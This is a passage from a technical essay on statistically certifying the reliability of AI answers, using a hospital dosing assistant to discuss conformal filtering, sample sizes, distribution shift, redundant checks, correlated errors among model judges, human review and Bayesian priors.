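Mohri and Hashimoto graded 50 GPT-4 answers in each of three areas. Before filtering, fewer than a third of the biographies contained no false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% but removed about half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers from 78% to 93%. GPT-4's original answer about John Estes listed four people of that name, and the filtered answer described only the blues guitarist.

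Removing a claim can make the rest of an answer misleading. If the assistant gives the usual dose and then says to halve it for patients on dialysis, the filter might remove only the second claim. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes an extension called coherent factuality, which keeps a reasoning step only if the steps it depends on also remain. This method needs a correct map of these dependencies, which may not exist. It also wouldn't help in the dialysis example, because the usual dose doesn't depend on the exception.

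The guarantee also applies only to what the grader labels as true. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-nano as the grader. On 200 claims, its labels matched one student's 76.5% of the time and another's 77%, while the two students' labels matched each other 73% of the time. A guarantee that 95% of answers contain no false claims is hard to interpret when graders disagree on about a quarter of the claims.

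### Conformal risk control

Mohri and Hashimoto's main method treats an answer with one false claim the same as an answer with ten. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed, replaces this yes-or-no outcome with a loss between 0 and some maximum *B*. The loss must never rise when the threshold becomes stricter. The method chooses the least strict threshold for which

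(sum of the losses on the calibration set + *B*) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The extra *B* allows for the new question, which could have the largest possible loss. If the examples are exchangeable, the average loss on new questions is at most α.

*IntroConformal* (2026) uses this approach for answers about images. It aims to limit the average share of false claims among those it keeps, and counts an empty answer as zero loss. That share can rise under a stricter threshold. If one of four claims is false and the filter removes a true one, the share goes from 25% to 33%. When Mohri and Hashimoto tried a similar target, they avoided the problem by requiring that all stricter thresholds also be acceptable.

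The dosing assistant could use conformal risk control to decide when to decline. The loss is 1 if it gives a wrong dose and 0 if it gives the right dose or declines. A stricter threshold can only turn wrong answers into declined ones, so the loss never rises. If *m* wrong answers in the calibration set score above the threshold, the condition becomes

(*m* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) ≤ α

This limits wrong doses as a share of all questions, including those the assistant declines, so the error rate among the doses it gives can be higher.

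### How many examples the dosing target needs

Even if no wrong answer scores above the threshold, meeting the hospitals' target requires at least 99,999 calibration examples, because *n* + 1 must be at least 100,000. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the assistant declines every question.

With exactly 99,999 examples, the hospitals would set the threshold just above the highest-scoring wrong answer. The error rate would then meet the target on average over many calibration sets, but the hospitals have only one. Their threshold is too low if that set contains none of the rare errors that score above it. The chance of this is about 37%, the same as in a zero-failure test with 99,999 trials. Reducing it to 5% takes about 300,000 examples.

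| Calibration examples | Wrong answers above the threshold | Limit on the average error rate, per 100,000 questions | Chance that the threshold obtained misses the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99,999 | 0 | 1.00 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 2 | 1.00 | 42% |
| 300,000 | 0 | 0.33 | 5% |
| 474,000 | 1 | 0.42 | 5% |

The chances in the last column assume that the assistant would miss the target if it answered everything. The second row shows what the ordinary conformal rule would choose with 300,000 examples. Collecting more examples doesn't make that rule safer in this respect, because the rule also permits more errors above the threshold as the number of examples grows. A certificate therefore has to state whether its limit holds on average or with 95% statistical confidence for the threshold in use.

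The difference also appears at ordinary error rates. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 examples in half, calibrated on one half and tested on the other. The share of correct outputs varied across splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because the test halves were small.

Unlike a zero-failure test, conformal prediction can still help the hospitals if an assistant makes a few errors in 300,000 trials. They can use the same graded answers to choose a threshold that excludes those errors and to bound the error rate above it, provided they fix the rule for choosing the threshold beforehand.

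### What confident errors do to the answer rate

An assistant can meet any error limit by declining every question, so the guarantee is useful only if enough answers remain. In the earlier example, an assistant got 1,000 of 100,000 questions wrong, and 200 of those errors scored 0.99 or above. A threshold of 0.80 would meet a limit of 0.3% and still let the assistant answer 90% of the questions.

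To meet the hospitals' limit, the threshold has to exceed the highest score among the 200 confident errors. If scores above 0.99 don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, only about one in 201 of the 69,800 right answers in that range would score higher than every error. The assistant would then answer roughly 350 of the 100,000 questions.

Even at an error level of 10%, conformal filtering can remove most of the claims in a model's answers. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, filtered GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions so that 90% would contain no unsupported claims. With Mohri and Hashimoto's frequency score, the filter kept an average of 24% of the claims. A score that combined four measures, with weights learned from separate examples, raised this to 39%.

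Cherian and colleagues also let the promised probability vary between questions so that most claims could stay in the answers. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering to a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while filtering to 63% kept almost all of it. Across the medical questions, the promised probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the filtered answers were correct. Such guarantees are useful to a reader who can check the answer, but a hospital could not accept a dose with a 63% guarantee.

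Chen and colleagues found the same problem when models had reliable reference documents. At high targets, many filtered answers were empty, and the usual measure counts an empty answer as correct. They recommend reporting the share of answers that are not empty and the accuracy of those answers.

A larger scoring model did not reliably help. On biographies, a small model trained to check whether a text supports a claim did about as well as gpt-oss-20b and used, by the researchers' estimates, about a thirtieth of the computation.

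### Certification by information lift

A score that separated confident errors from right answers would allow a lower threshold. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics*, propose one that compares the model with a generic "skeleton", such as a table of how common words are in a subject. The lift of a token is

lift = ln(probability under the model) − ln(probability under the skeleton)

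If the model gives the gene name "BRCA1" a probability of 0.10 and the skeleton gives it 0.01, the lift is ln(0.10/0.01), or about 2.3. A common word such as "the" has a lift near zero. The method sets negative lifts to zero, caps large ones at 12 and averages them over the answer. The system answers only if the average reaches a threshold.

On eight datasets, with a target of 2% errors among the answers given, this method answered 77.0% of questions, 10 percentage points more than the best competing method. The researchers also collected 100 biomedical questions to which a model gave confident, dangerous wrong answers. Information lift blocked 96% of these errors, compared with 18% to 31% for the other methods. One blocked answer, which recommended the ulcer drug cimetidine for lung cancer, had an average lift of 2.1, below the threshold of 4.5.

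These experimental results are promising, but they don't establish a certificate. Akter and colleagues say that the 96% is not a guaranteed rate. The theory also assumes that the tail of the lifts is no heavier than a particular limit, and 15% of the model-dataset combinations failed a test of that assumption. The researchers widened the margins in those cases.

A more basic problem is that the published procedure for setting the threshold uses neither the target error rate nor any record of which answers were correct. It takes the average lift in the calibration set and subtracts a margin. That can bound the average lift, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on errors unless someone has shown how lift and errors are related. In the experiments, the researchers used ordinary tuning to choose thresholds that gave about 2% errors on separate validation data.

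Akter and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the answer rate that depends on how much information the score carries about correctness. With 0.1 nats of information and a 2% error target, the limit is 33%. This limit doesn't account for the model's existing accuracy. A model that is wrong on 1% of questions could meet a 2% target by answering all of them, even with a score that carries no information about correctness.

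### An average can hide a group

An overall guarantee can hold while the assistant does badly for one group of patients. Suppose newborns account for 0.5% of questions and the error limit is 1%. The assistant could give the wrong dose in half of its answers about newborns and still meet the limit, as long as it was wrong on no more than 0.75% of the other questions. Even with a limit of one in 100,000, it could be wrong on one newborn question in 500 if it made no other errors.

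Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every individual question, a property known as conditional coverage. Cherian and colleagues explain that earlier work proved that, without strong assumptions about the data, a method can provide this exactly only by giving useless answers, such as a list that includes nearly everything or a filter that removes nearly everything.

Guarantees for groups chosen beforehand are possible. Cherian and colleagues replace the single threshold with one that depends on features of the question, such as its topic. They fit it by quantile regression, which estimates the level that a chosen share of scores stays below. The result is

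P(the filtered answer is acceptable | the question is in group *G*) = 1 − α for every group *G*

The groups may overlap, so the hospitals could list both newborns and dialysis patients. The exact equality requires a slightly randomized threshold.

Cherian and colleagues tested this on 8,516 short biographies written by GPT-3.5, allowing up to three false claims in each. With one threshold for everyone, how close the results came to the target varied with how often people viewed the person's Wikipedia page. The group method came close to the target at every level of popularity, but it removed more claims about obscure people. A safety filter should do this, although it makes the biographies least helpful where the model's knowledge is weakest.

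As in a zero-failure test, each group needs its own evidence, so an error limit of one in 100,000 for newborns requires at least 99,999 graded questions about newborns. A group that nobody listed has no guarantee.

### When calibration and use differ

Conformal guarantees can fail by a wide margin when the calibration examples don't match real use. Chen and colleagues set a threshold using 50 of Mohri and Hashimoto's graded GPT-4 examples, then used it to filter the answers of small open models. The share of outputs without false claims could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The guarantee held better when the calibration and test answers came from the same model.

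They also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Accuracy fell sharply as the share rose. Putting the same share of false claims into the calibration set restored the target accuracy but left many more answers empty. The filter also missed its target when the calibration set contained only 10% false claims and the test answers contained 25%, so the hospitals would have to predict how common such errors will be.

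The guarantee can fail when the calibration and test questions come from different subjects. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) calibrated 16 models on multiple-choice questions from one subject and tested them on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. The target coverage was 90%. Every model fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several fell at least slightly below it on more than half.

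Technical settings matter even when the questions and the trained model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, and temperature, which controls how strongly the probabilities favour the top answer. They ran eight small models with 4-bit quantization and a temperature of 0.5, and calibrated them under the same settings or under each of 11 others. The target was again 90%.

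| Questions | Same settings | Average of the other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

The ten-example calculation shows how this happens. The assistant gave 500 mg a probability of 0.60 and 250 mg a probability of 0.32, and it listed every dose with a probability of at least 0.30. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which changes the two values to 0.77 and 0.22. The 250 mg dose is now below 0.30, so the assistant no longer lists it. For an assistant that declines when its top score is low, the same change pushes more answers above the threshold, including wrong ones.

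The effect was uneven. Average coverage stayed within a few points of the target on a fourth set of questions, about commands for mobile phones, but in another experiment one model's coverage fell to 22% on DBpedia-14 under the worst mismatch. Doula and Mühlhäuser present two further experiments as isolating quantization and temperature, but they fixed only the setting in use and let both vary in calibration, so the experiments don't show how much each setting contributes.

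Their simplest remedy is to calibrate under every setting that might be used and apply the highest threshold. This restored 90% coverage in nearly all cases but made the lists longer. For the dosing target, 12 combinations of settings would require 3.6 million graded answers. The hospitals would do better to specify the temperature and quantization in the certificate and require recalibration if either changes.

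### Weighted and adaptive methods

Several variants relax exchangeability, but each needs some other assumption or more information.

| Method | How it sets the threshold | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted conformal prediction | Weights calibration examples by the density ratio | The correct ratio, and the same chance of each answer being right for a given question |
| Fixed weights | Favours examples that seem similar or recent | Scores distributed much as in calibration; any difference weakens the guarantee |
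| Domain-shift-aware | Estimates the weights from the meaning of the questions | Ungraded questions from the new setting, and similar scores for similar questions |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Changes the error level after each graded answer | Prompt grading in use; the guarantee covers only the long-run average |

Weighted conformal prediction suits a children's hospital that wants to reuse a general hospital's 300,000 examples. Each newborn example gets a weight of 40 and every other example a weight of about 0.8. The new question also gets a weight, and the method counts it as a possible error however high the threshold is. A newborn question would carry 40 of a total weight of about 300,000, or 13 in 100,000. That alone exceeds the limit of one in 100,000, so the assistant would have to decline every newborn question, a fifth of all questions at the children's hospital. For other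 patients, the threshold could still be finite.

The density ratio is very hard to estimate for free text. Lin and colleagues convert each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then use a classifier to estimate the ratio from those numbers. They give every new question the largest weight found in the calibration set so that a single unusual question can't make the threshold infinite. Their method raised median coverage for all 16 models and made the lists only modestly longer. Coverage improved most where the standard method had missed its target by the most.

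Their guarantee is 90% minus a gap that depends on how much the distribution of scores differs between the old and new settings. Measuring that gap requires graded answers from the new setting. A gap of one percentage point hardly matters for a 90% target, but it would far exceed the hospitals' limit. In the children's hospital, the method would also give every question a weight of 40, so the assistant would have to decline them all.

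Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, needs no assumption about how the questions change. After each answer, it updates the working error level:

new level = old level + γ × (α − error)

Here *error* is 1 after a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. A wrong answer makes the system more cautious, and any other answer makes it slightly less cautious.

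With α at one in 100,000 and γ at 0.005, a single wrong dose would push the working level below zero, and the assistant would decline every question until the level recovered. Each declined question raises the level by only 0.00000005, so recovery would take about 100,000 questions, or nearly four days. The long-run error rate would stay near the target, but only if someone noticed each wrong dose soon after the assistant gave it.

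## Very low failure rates, repair and redundant checks

Aviation's limits are far stricter than the hospitals' one error in 100,000. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement for civil airliners of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

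Engineers have tried to avoid the enormous tests these limits require by repairing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement, or by combining several systems so that one catches another's errors. Both methods can improve a system, but showing how rare its failures are still requires long tests.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a program that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A program exactly at this limit would run for 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and manufacturers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies. By the rule of three, showing with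 95% confidence that a program meets the limit would take about 30 billion hours of testing without a failure.

Reliability growth models are meant to shorten testing time. Testers run a program until it fails, repair the fault and run it again. They then fit a curve to the falling failure rate to predict the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data on a program called A1, whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six measurements. In the fitted model, each repair divides the failure rate by about four.

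| Bug | Failure rate per input in the model | Average number of inputs to find it | Time at ten inputs a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | 6 in 100,000 | 16,000 | 26 minutes |
| 8th | 1.5 in 100,000 | 65,000 | 1.8 hours |
| 16th | 1.9 in 10 billion | 5.3 billion | 17 years |
| 23rd | 9.4 in a million billion | 107 trillion | 340,000 years |

At ten inputs a second, the program would meet the requirement only after 23 repairs, and finding the last of those bugs alone would take 340,000 years. For five other programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

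The fitted line is also optimistic. Over the last four measurements, A1's failure rate fell by a factor of only about 1.5 per repair. The model predicts a failure rate below one in 100,000 at the ninth bug, but at the slower pace the program would reach that rate at about the 17th.

Late repairs usually achieve less because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, cites records from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and no growth model can rule out that the latest repair made the program much worse. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat a repaired program as new and count only failure-free running since the repair. The hospitals would then need to test the dosing assistant again after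 a correction, as they would after any other model update.

### Programs that fail together

The last part of Butler and Finelli's argument concerns redundancy. Suppose three teams write the same program, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. At one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, its probability of failing in a given hour could be anywhere between zero and about 1%.

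Tests can't establish independence at such low rates. The system fails whenever two versions fail together, so testers have to show that joint failures are as rare as the system's permitted failures. That takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably show no joint failure. A tester who concluded that the versions were independent would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

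Experiments at higher failure rates have repeatedly found that versions do not fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program for a missile-defence system without communicating, then tested every version on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected under independence. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

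Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible groups of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and two better ones could easily outvote it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, almost as many as the 429 on which at least two programs failed.

### AI that answers separate questions

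Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently but can run quickly in testing. If each test takes a tenth of a second, showing the same reliability would take about 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, and 16 days for one that receives one a month. They doubt that many real-time systems would qualify, since systems that receive inputs less often usually need more time to process each one. Testers also have to decide whether each output is correct, which can take longer than running the program.

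The dosing assistant mostly fits this exception. Its questions are separate, so a developer can run many copies at once and collect 300,000 answers quickly. The hospitals' target is also much looser than an aircraft's. At 100 errors a year, the assistant would give a confident wrong dose about every 88 hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as low reliability. So their argument doesn't show that certifying the assistant is infeasible.

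Grading is still slow, however. A pharmacist would need 10,000 hours to grade even the hospitals' test, and 100 million hours, or about 50,000 working years, to grade a test for a target of one error in a billion. The exception is most useful where a program can grade the answers, as it can for arithmetic. It is less useful for an AI agent that works for hours on one task, because each trial is long and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

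Faster computers have already made very long tests of some ordinary software possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that doubts about the test itself then matter more, such as whether the program that judges the outputs is correct.

### The dispute over untestable targets

Engineers disagree about what to do when a target is too strict to test. Littlewood and Strigini think software risk should be assessed in numbers if society assesses other risks that way. When the evidence for a required failure rate is missing, the options are to openly accept a looser requirement, rely less on the software, or not use it. British nuclear guidance took the second option. It lets plants claim no better than one failure in 10,000 demands for software, so they also need separate protection.

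Some engineers reject failure probabilities for design faults altogether, because they think the figures are impossible to establish and that demanding them wastes resources and tempts people to deceive themselves. A related argument is that design faults aren't random, because a faulty program fails every time it receives the same input under the same conditions. Littlewood replies that nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next arrive, so the failures are still uncertain. The argument that faults aren't random is even weaker for language models, which can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

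Others defend certification based on how developers build and check their software. The aviation standard DO-178B took this approach and set no failure rate for software, on the grounds that no available method could give a trustworthy figure. Its defenders cite arguments like Butler and Finelli's. Littlewood and Strigini object that there is little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices reduce failures. The same is true of standards that assign stricter practices to higher integrity levels.

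A good record is only modest evidence that the next project will succeed. If a development method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next project an 11 in 12 chance of success. This leaves about an 8% chance of failure, even if the new project closely resembles the old ones.

Critics of numerical failure rates are right that stating a rate that nobody can test gives false precision. But choosing between two sets of practices still requires comparing how often each leads to accidents. Good practice can also support the claim that a program contains no faults at all. That may be plausible for a short program that blocks doses above a fixed maximum, but hardly for a large language model.

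Littlewood and Strigini say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on what evidence its developers can collect. Other writers often credit them with a universal limit of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but they did not set one. The hospitals' target is achievable because each trial is short and a pharmacist can judge it.

### Asking again and judging the answers

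AI developers also use redundancy. They ask a model the same question several times, have a second model judge the answers, or send them to a human reviewer. Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, prove that under certain assumptions, errors fall exponentially with repetition. If a model answers a given question correctly with probability *p*, the probability that all of *N* independent attempts are wrong is

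(1 − *p*)ᴺ

In one task, a small model had to find the sixth word of a sentence and got it right 46% of the time. If attempts were independent, ten would all be wrong only about 0.2% of the time.

The system still has to recognise a correct answer among the ten. Rautenberg and Schippkus use a model as a judge and also run it repeatedly. If each verdict independently has a 25% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority of 17 verdicts accepts a wrong answer about 1.2% of the time.

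The proof assumes that the question is fixed, that a clear rule determines the right answer, and that the attempts are independent. The judge's errors fall in this way only if its votes are also independent and each is more likely to reject a wrong answer than to accept it. The experiments used only three word-finding tasks and a simulated judge that gave the wrong verdict at random a quarter of the time. They confirm the arithmetic but don't test whether a real judge's errors are independent.

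The assumption of a fixed question is especially important because *p* can differ greatly between questions. Suppose the dosing assistant gets one answer in 1,000 wrong. If every question carries the same risk, all three attempts will be wrong on only one question in a billion. If the assistant instead always fails on one question in 1,000, neither repetition nor a majority vote removes any of these systematic errors.

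Even when one of several different models gives the right answer, a majority vote may not select it. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

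### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. Engineers often describe it with Fleming's beta factor, the share of a component's failures that affect the whole group at once. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default model in safety standards such as IEC 61508.

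Suppose a model judge and a pharmacist each miss one wrong dose in 1,000. If *q* is this miss rate and β is the share of misses with a common cause, both checks miss a wrong dose with a probability of about

β × *q* + ((1 − β) × *q*)²

The first term covers common causes, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Missed by both of two checks | Missed by all of three checks |
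|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

If a tenth of the misses have a common cause, two checks let through about 100 times as many errors as two independent checks would. A third check with the same weakness adds almost nothing. Removing the common cause would help more, for example by giving one check a different source of information.

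The checks can fail together even if they share no information or training, because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of wrong doses are hard to spot, and each check independently misses 10% of those but none of the others. Each check then misses one wrong dose in 1,000, as before, and one in 10,000 gets past both.

To learn how often both checks miss the same wrong dose, the hospitals would have to send the same wrong doses through both, rather than measure each check separately. If at least one check caught each of 3,000 representative wrong doses, the upper bound on the joint miss rate would be one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Supporting the one-in-a-million rate calculated by assuming the checks fail independently would take 3 million wrong doses, with none missed by both.

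The part of a system that combines the answers can also fail. If the voting step fails 5% of the time, the system will fail at least that often, however many models vote, as Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Agents, More Reliable?*. They had three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals, ten times each. GPT-5-mini made no errors in 90 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 87, and a small Qwen model made 30 in 90. A majority vote failed once in 90 runs, so it protected against the weakest model's errors but did not beat the best model. Nine chemicals are too few to tell with any certainty whether the vote or the best model is more reliable.

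### How often language models share errors

For rare errors, the correlation between two checks plays almost the same role as the beta factor. If each check misses a share *q* of errors and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss a share

*q*² + ρ × *q* × (1 − *q*)

With *q* at one in 1,000 and ρ at 0.1, the result is again about one in 10,000. Measured correlations between language models are often much higher than 0.1.

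Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two replies was better. The table shows their results on 400 pairs. The open models are small, and anyone can download their weights. The three-model group is GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Judges | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of majority vote |
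|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The leading models were more accurate, but they shared more of their errors. GPT, Claude and Grok erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent, although they come from three different companies. Adding weaker models made the group's errors more independent, but the larger group's vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models.

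If a correlation of 0.56 also held for two checks that each miss one wrong dose in 1,000, both would miss about one in 1,800, which is about 560 times the rate expected if the checks were independent. Nobody knows whether the correlation would hold at such low error rates, because the judges in this experiment made errors on about 8% of the pairs. Butler and Finelli's warning about extrapolation therefore applies to measured correlations too.

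Larger studies also find that different models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for models from the same company. Using one model's answers to grade the others inflated the weaker models' scores.

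Unanimous agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and chose to include items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be reasonable alternative readings. Dosing questions usually have clearer answers, but the hospitals would still need to measure how often their checks fail together.

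Whether two models come from different companies is a poor guide to how different they are. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) estimated this difference from how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to two models' replies. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, the pairs whose replies differed most by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The measure could help the hospitals choose a second model, but the overall relationship was modest, and even dissimilar models shared errors.

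### Human reviewers

A pharmacist has different training from a language model, but usually sees the model's answer before judging it, so a wrong answer can lead the pharmacist into the same error. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, and notes that fluent explanations make a model's answers seem more credible. In the experiment with radiologists described earlier, wrong suggestions strongly affected even very experienced readers.

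Sources help reviewers on average but can also mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer skin-disease questions alone, then showed them a model's answer with its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the model's advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

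The physicians were less likely to resist wrong advice when the sources seemed to support it. When a physician was initially right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the sources were supportive. But the results suggest that human review is weakest against the most convincing errors, which a second model may also miss.

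Other studies report much less harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments of tissue samples, or about 7%. Time pressure made their errors larger but not more frequent. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which readers adopted a harmful AI error in 12 observations, or 0.2%.

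These percentages include cases in which the AI was right, so they are not miss rates for a human check. The lung model was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, so the 12 harmful adoptions amount to one for every ten wrong predictions. A pharmacist who accepted one in ten of the assistant's wrong doses would reduce its error rate by a factor of ten. That reduction is useful, but a miss rate of one in ten is far higher than the one in 1,000 assumed above.

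Adding a person doesn't guarantee better results than the AI alone, either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which doctors working with AI on diagnosis or treatment decisions did not automatically outperform the AI. It also describes an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

The hospitals could make the human check more independent by having a pharmacist calculate the dose without seeing the assistant's answer. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also wrote down their own answers first, but they could change them after seeing the model's. A program should therefore compare the two doses and send any difference to a second pharmacist. At two minutes per question, checking all 10 million questions a year this way would take about 333,000 hours, the work of roughly 200 full-time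 pharmacists. The hospitals would probably have to reserve it for the most dangerous drugs. Even then, the pharmacist and the assistant can arrive at the same wrong dose if the patient's record contains the wrong weight.

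## Prior evidence and release in stages

A zero-failure test doesn't take into account what the hospitals knew before it began. The dosing assistant needs 300,000 clean trials whether its developer has a long record of safe systems or has never built one. Bayesian methods let testers count earlier evidence, which can shorten the test a great deal, or lengthen it if the hospitals start out doubtful. More evidence arrives after release, as long as somebody notices the errors.

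### How a prior belief changes the test

An assessor who uses Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about the failure rate before the test. The assessor then updates the prior with the test results to get a posterior confidence, the probability that this assistant's failure rate is below the limit, given the prior and the results. A posterior confidence of 95% therefore does not mean the same as a statistical confidence of 95%.

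The usual prior for a failure rate is a Beta distribution, whose shape depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*. It is easy to update: after *n* trials without a failure, *b* becomes *b* + *n* and *a* stays the same. But the choice of *a* and *b* can introduce assumptions that the assessor didn't intend. With both at 1, every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, and meeting the dosing target takes one trial fewer than the zero-failure test. With both at ½, another standard choice for assessors with no prior knowledge, it takes only about 192,000 trials, which is about a third fewer, even though the assessor has no additional evidence about the assistant.

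The effect is worse when the assessor does have a belief. Suppose the hospitals are 90% sure that the failure rate is below one in a million. A Beta distribution with *a* at 1 and *b* at 2.3 million fits that belief. But the same curve puts the chance of a rate above one in 100,000 at one in 10 billion, a level of confidence the hospitals never claimed. They could then approve the assistant without a single trial.

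Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by using only the beliefs the assessor states and the worst prior consistent with them. Zhao, Robu and colleagues prove in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2020) that the worst prior here has just two points. It puts 90% of the probability at a rate of exactly one in a million, the highest the stated belief allows, and the other 10% just above the limit of one in 100,000. Putting that 10% at a much higher rate would weaken the conclusion less, because an assistant with such a rate would probably fail during the test.

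| Possible failure rate | Prior belief | Chance of 100,000 clean trials | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 90.5% | 81.4% |
| Just above 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 36.8% | 3.7% |

The posterior confidence is the first product divided by the sum of both, or about 96%. In general, if θ is the belief that the rate is at most ε, and *p* is the limit,

posterior confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

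| Prior belief in 1 in 1,000,000 | Posterior confidence after 100,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 571,000 |
| 50% | 71% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 91% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 96% | 83,000 |

An assessor whose belief is weaker than about 56% needs more trials than the zero-failure test requires. However long the assessor tests, the results cannot support a limit stricter than one in a million, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates.

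A single failure greatly increases the number of trials this method requires. The 90% in the worst prior then moves down to the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible, where a failure is least likely. If that rate is one in a billion, the hospitals need about a million trials in total instead of 83,000. The exact binomial test with one failure allowed requires 474,000.

### What can justify the belief

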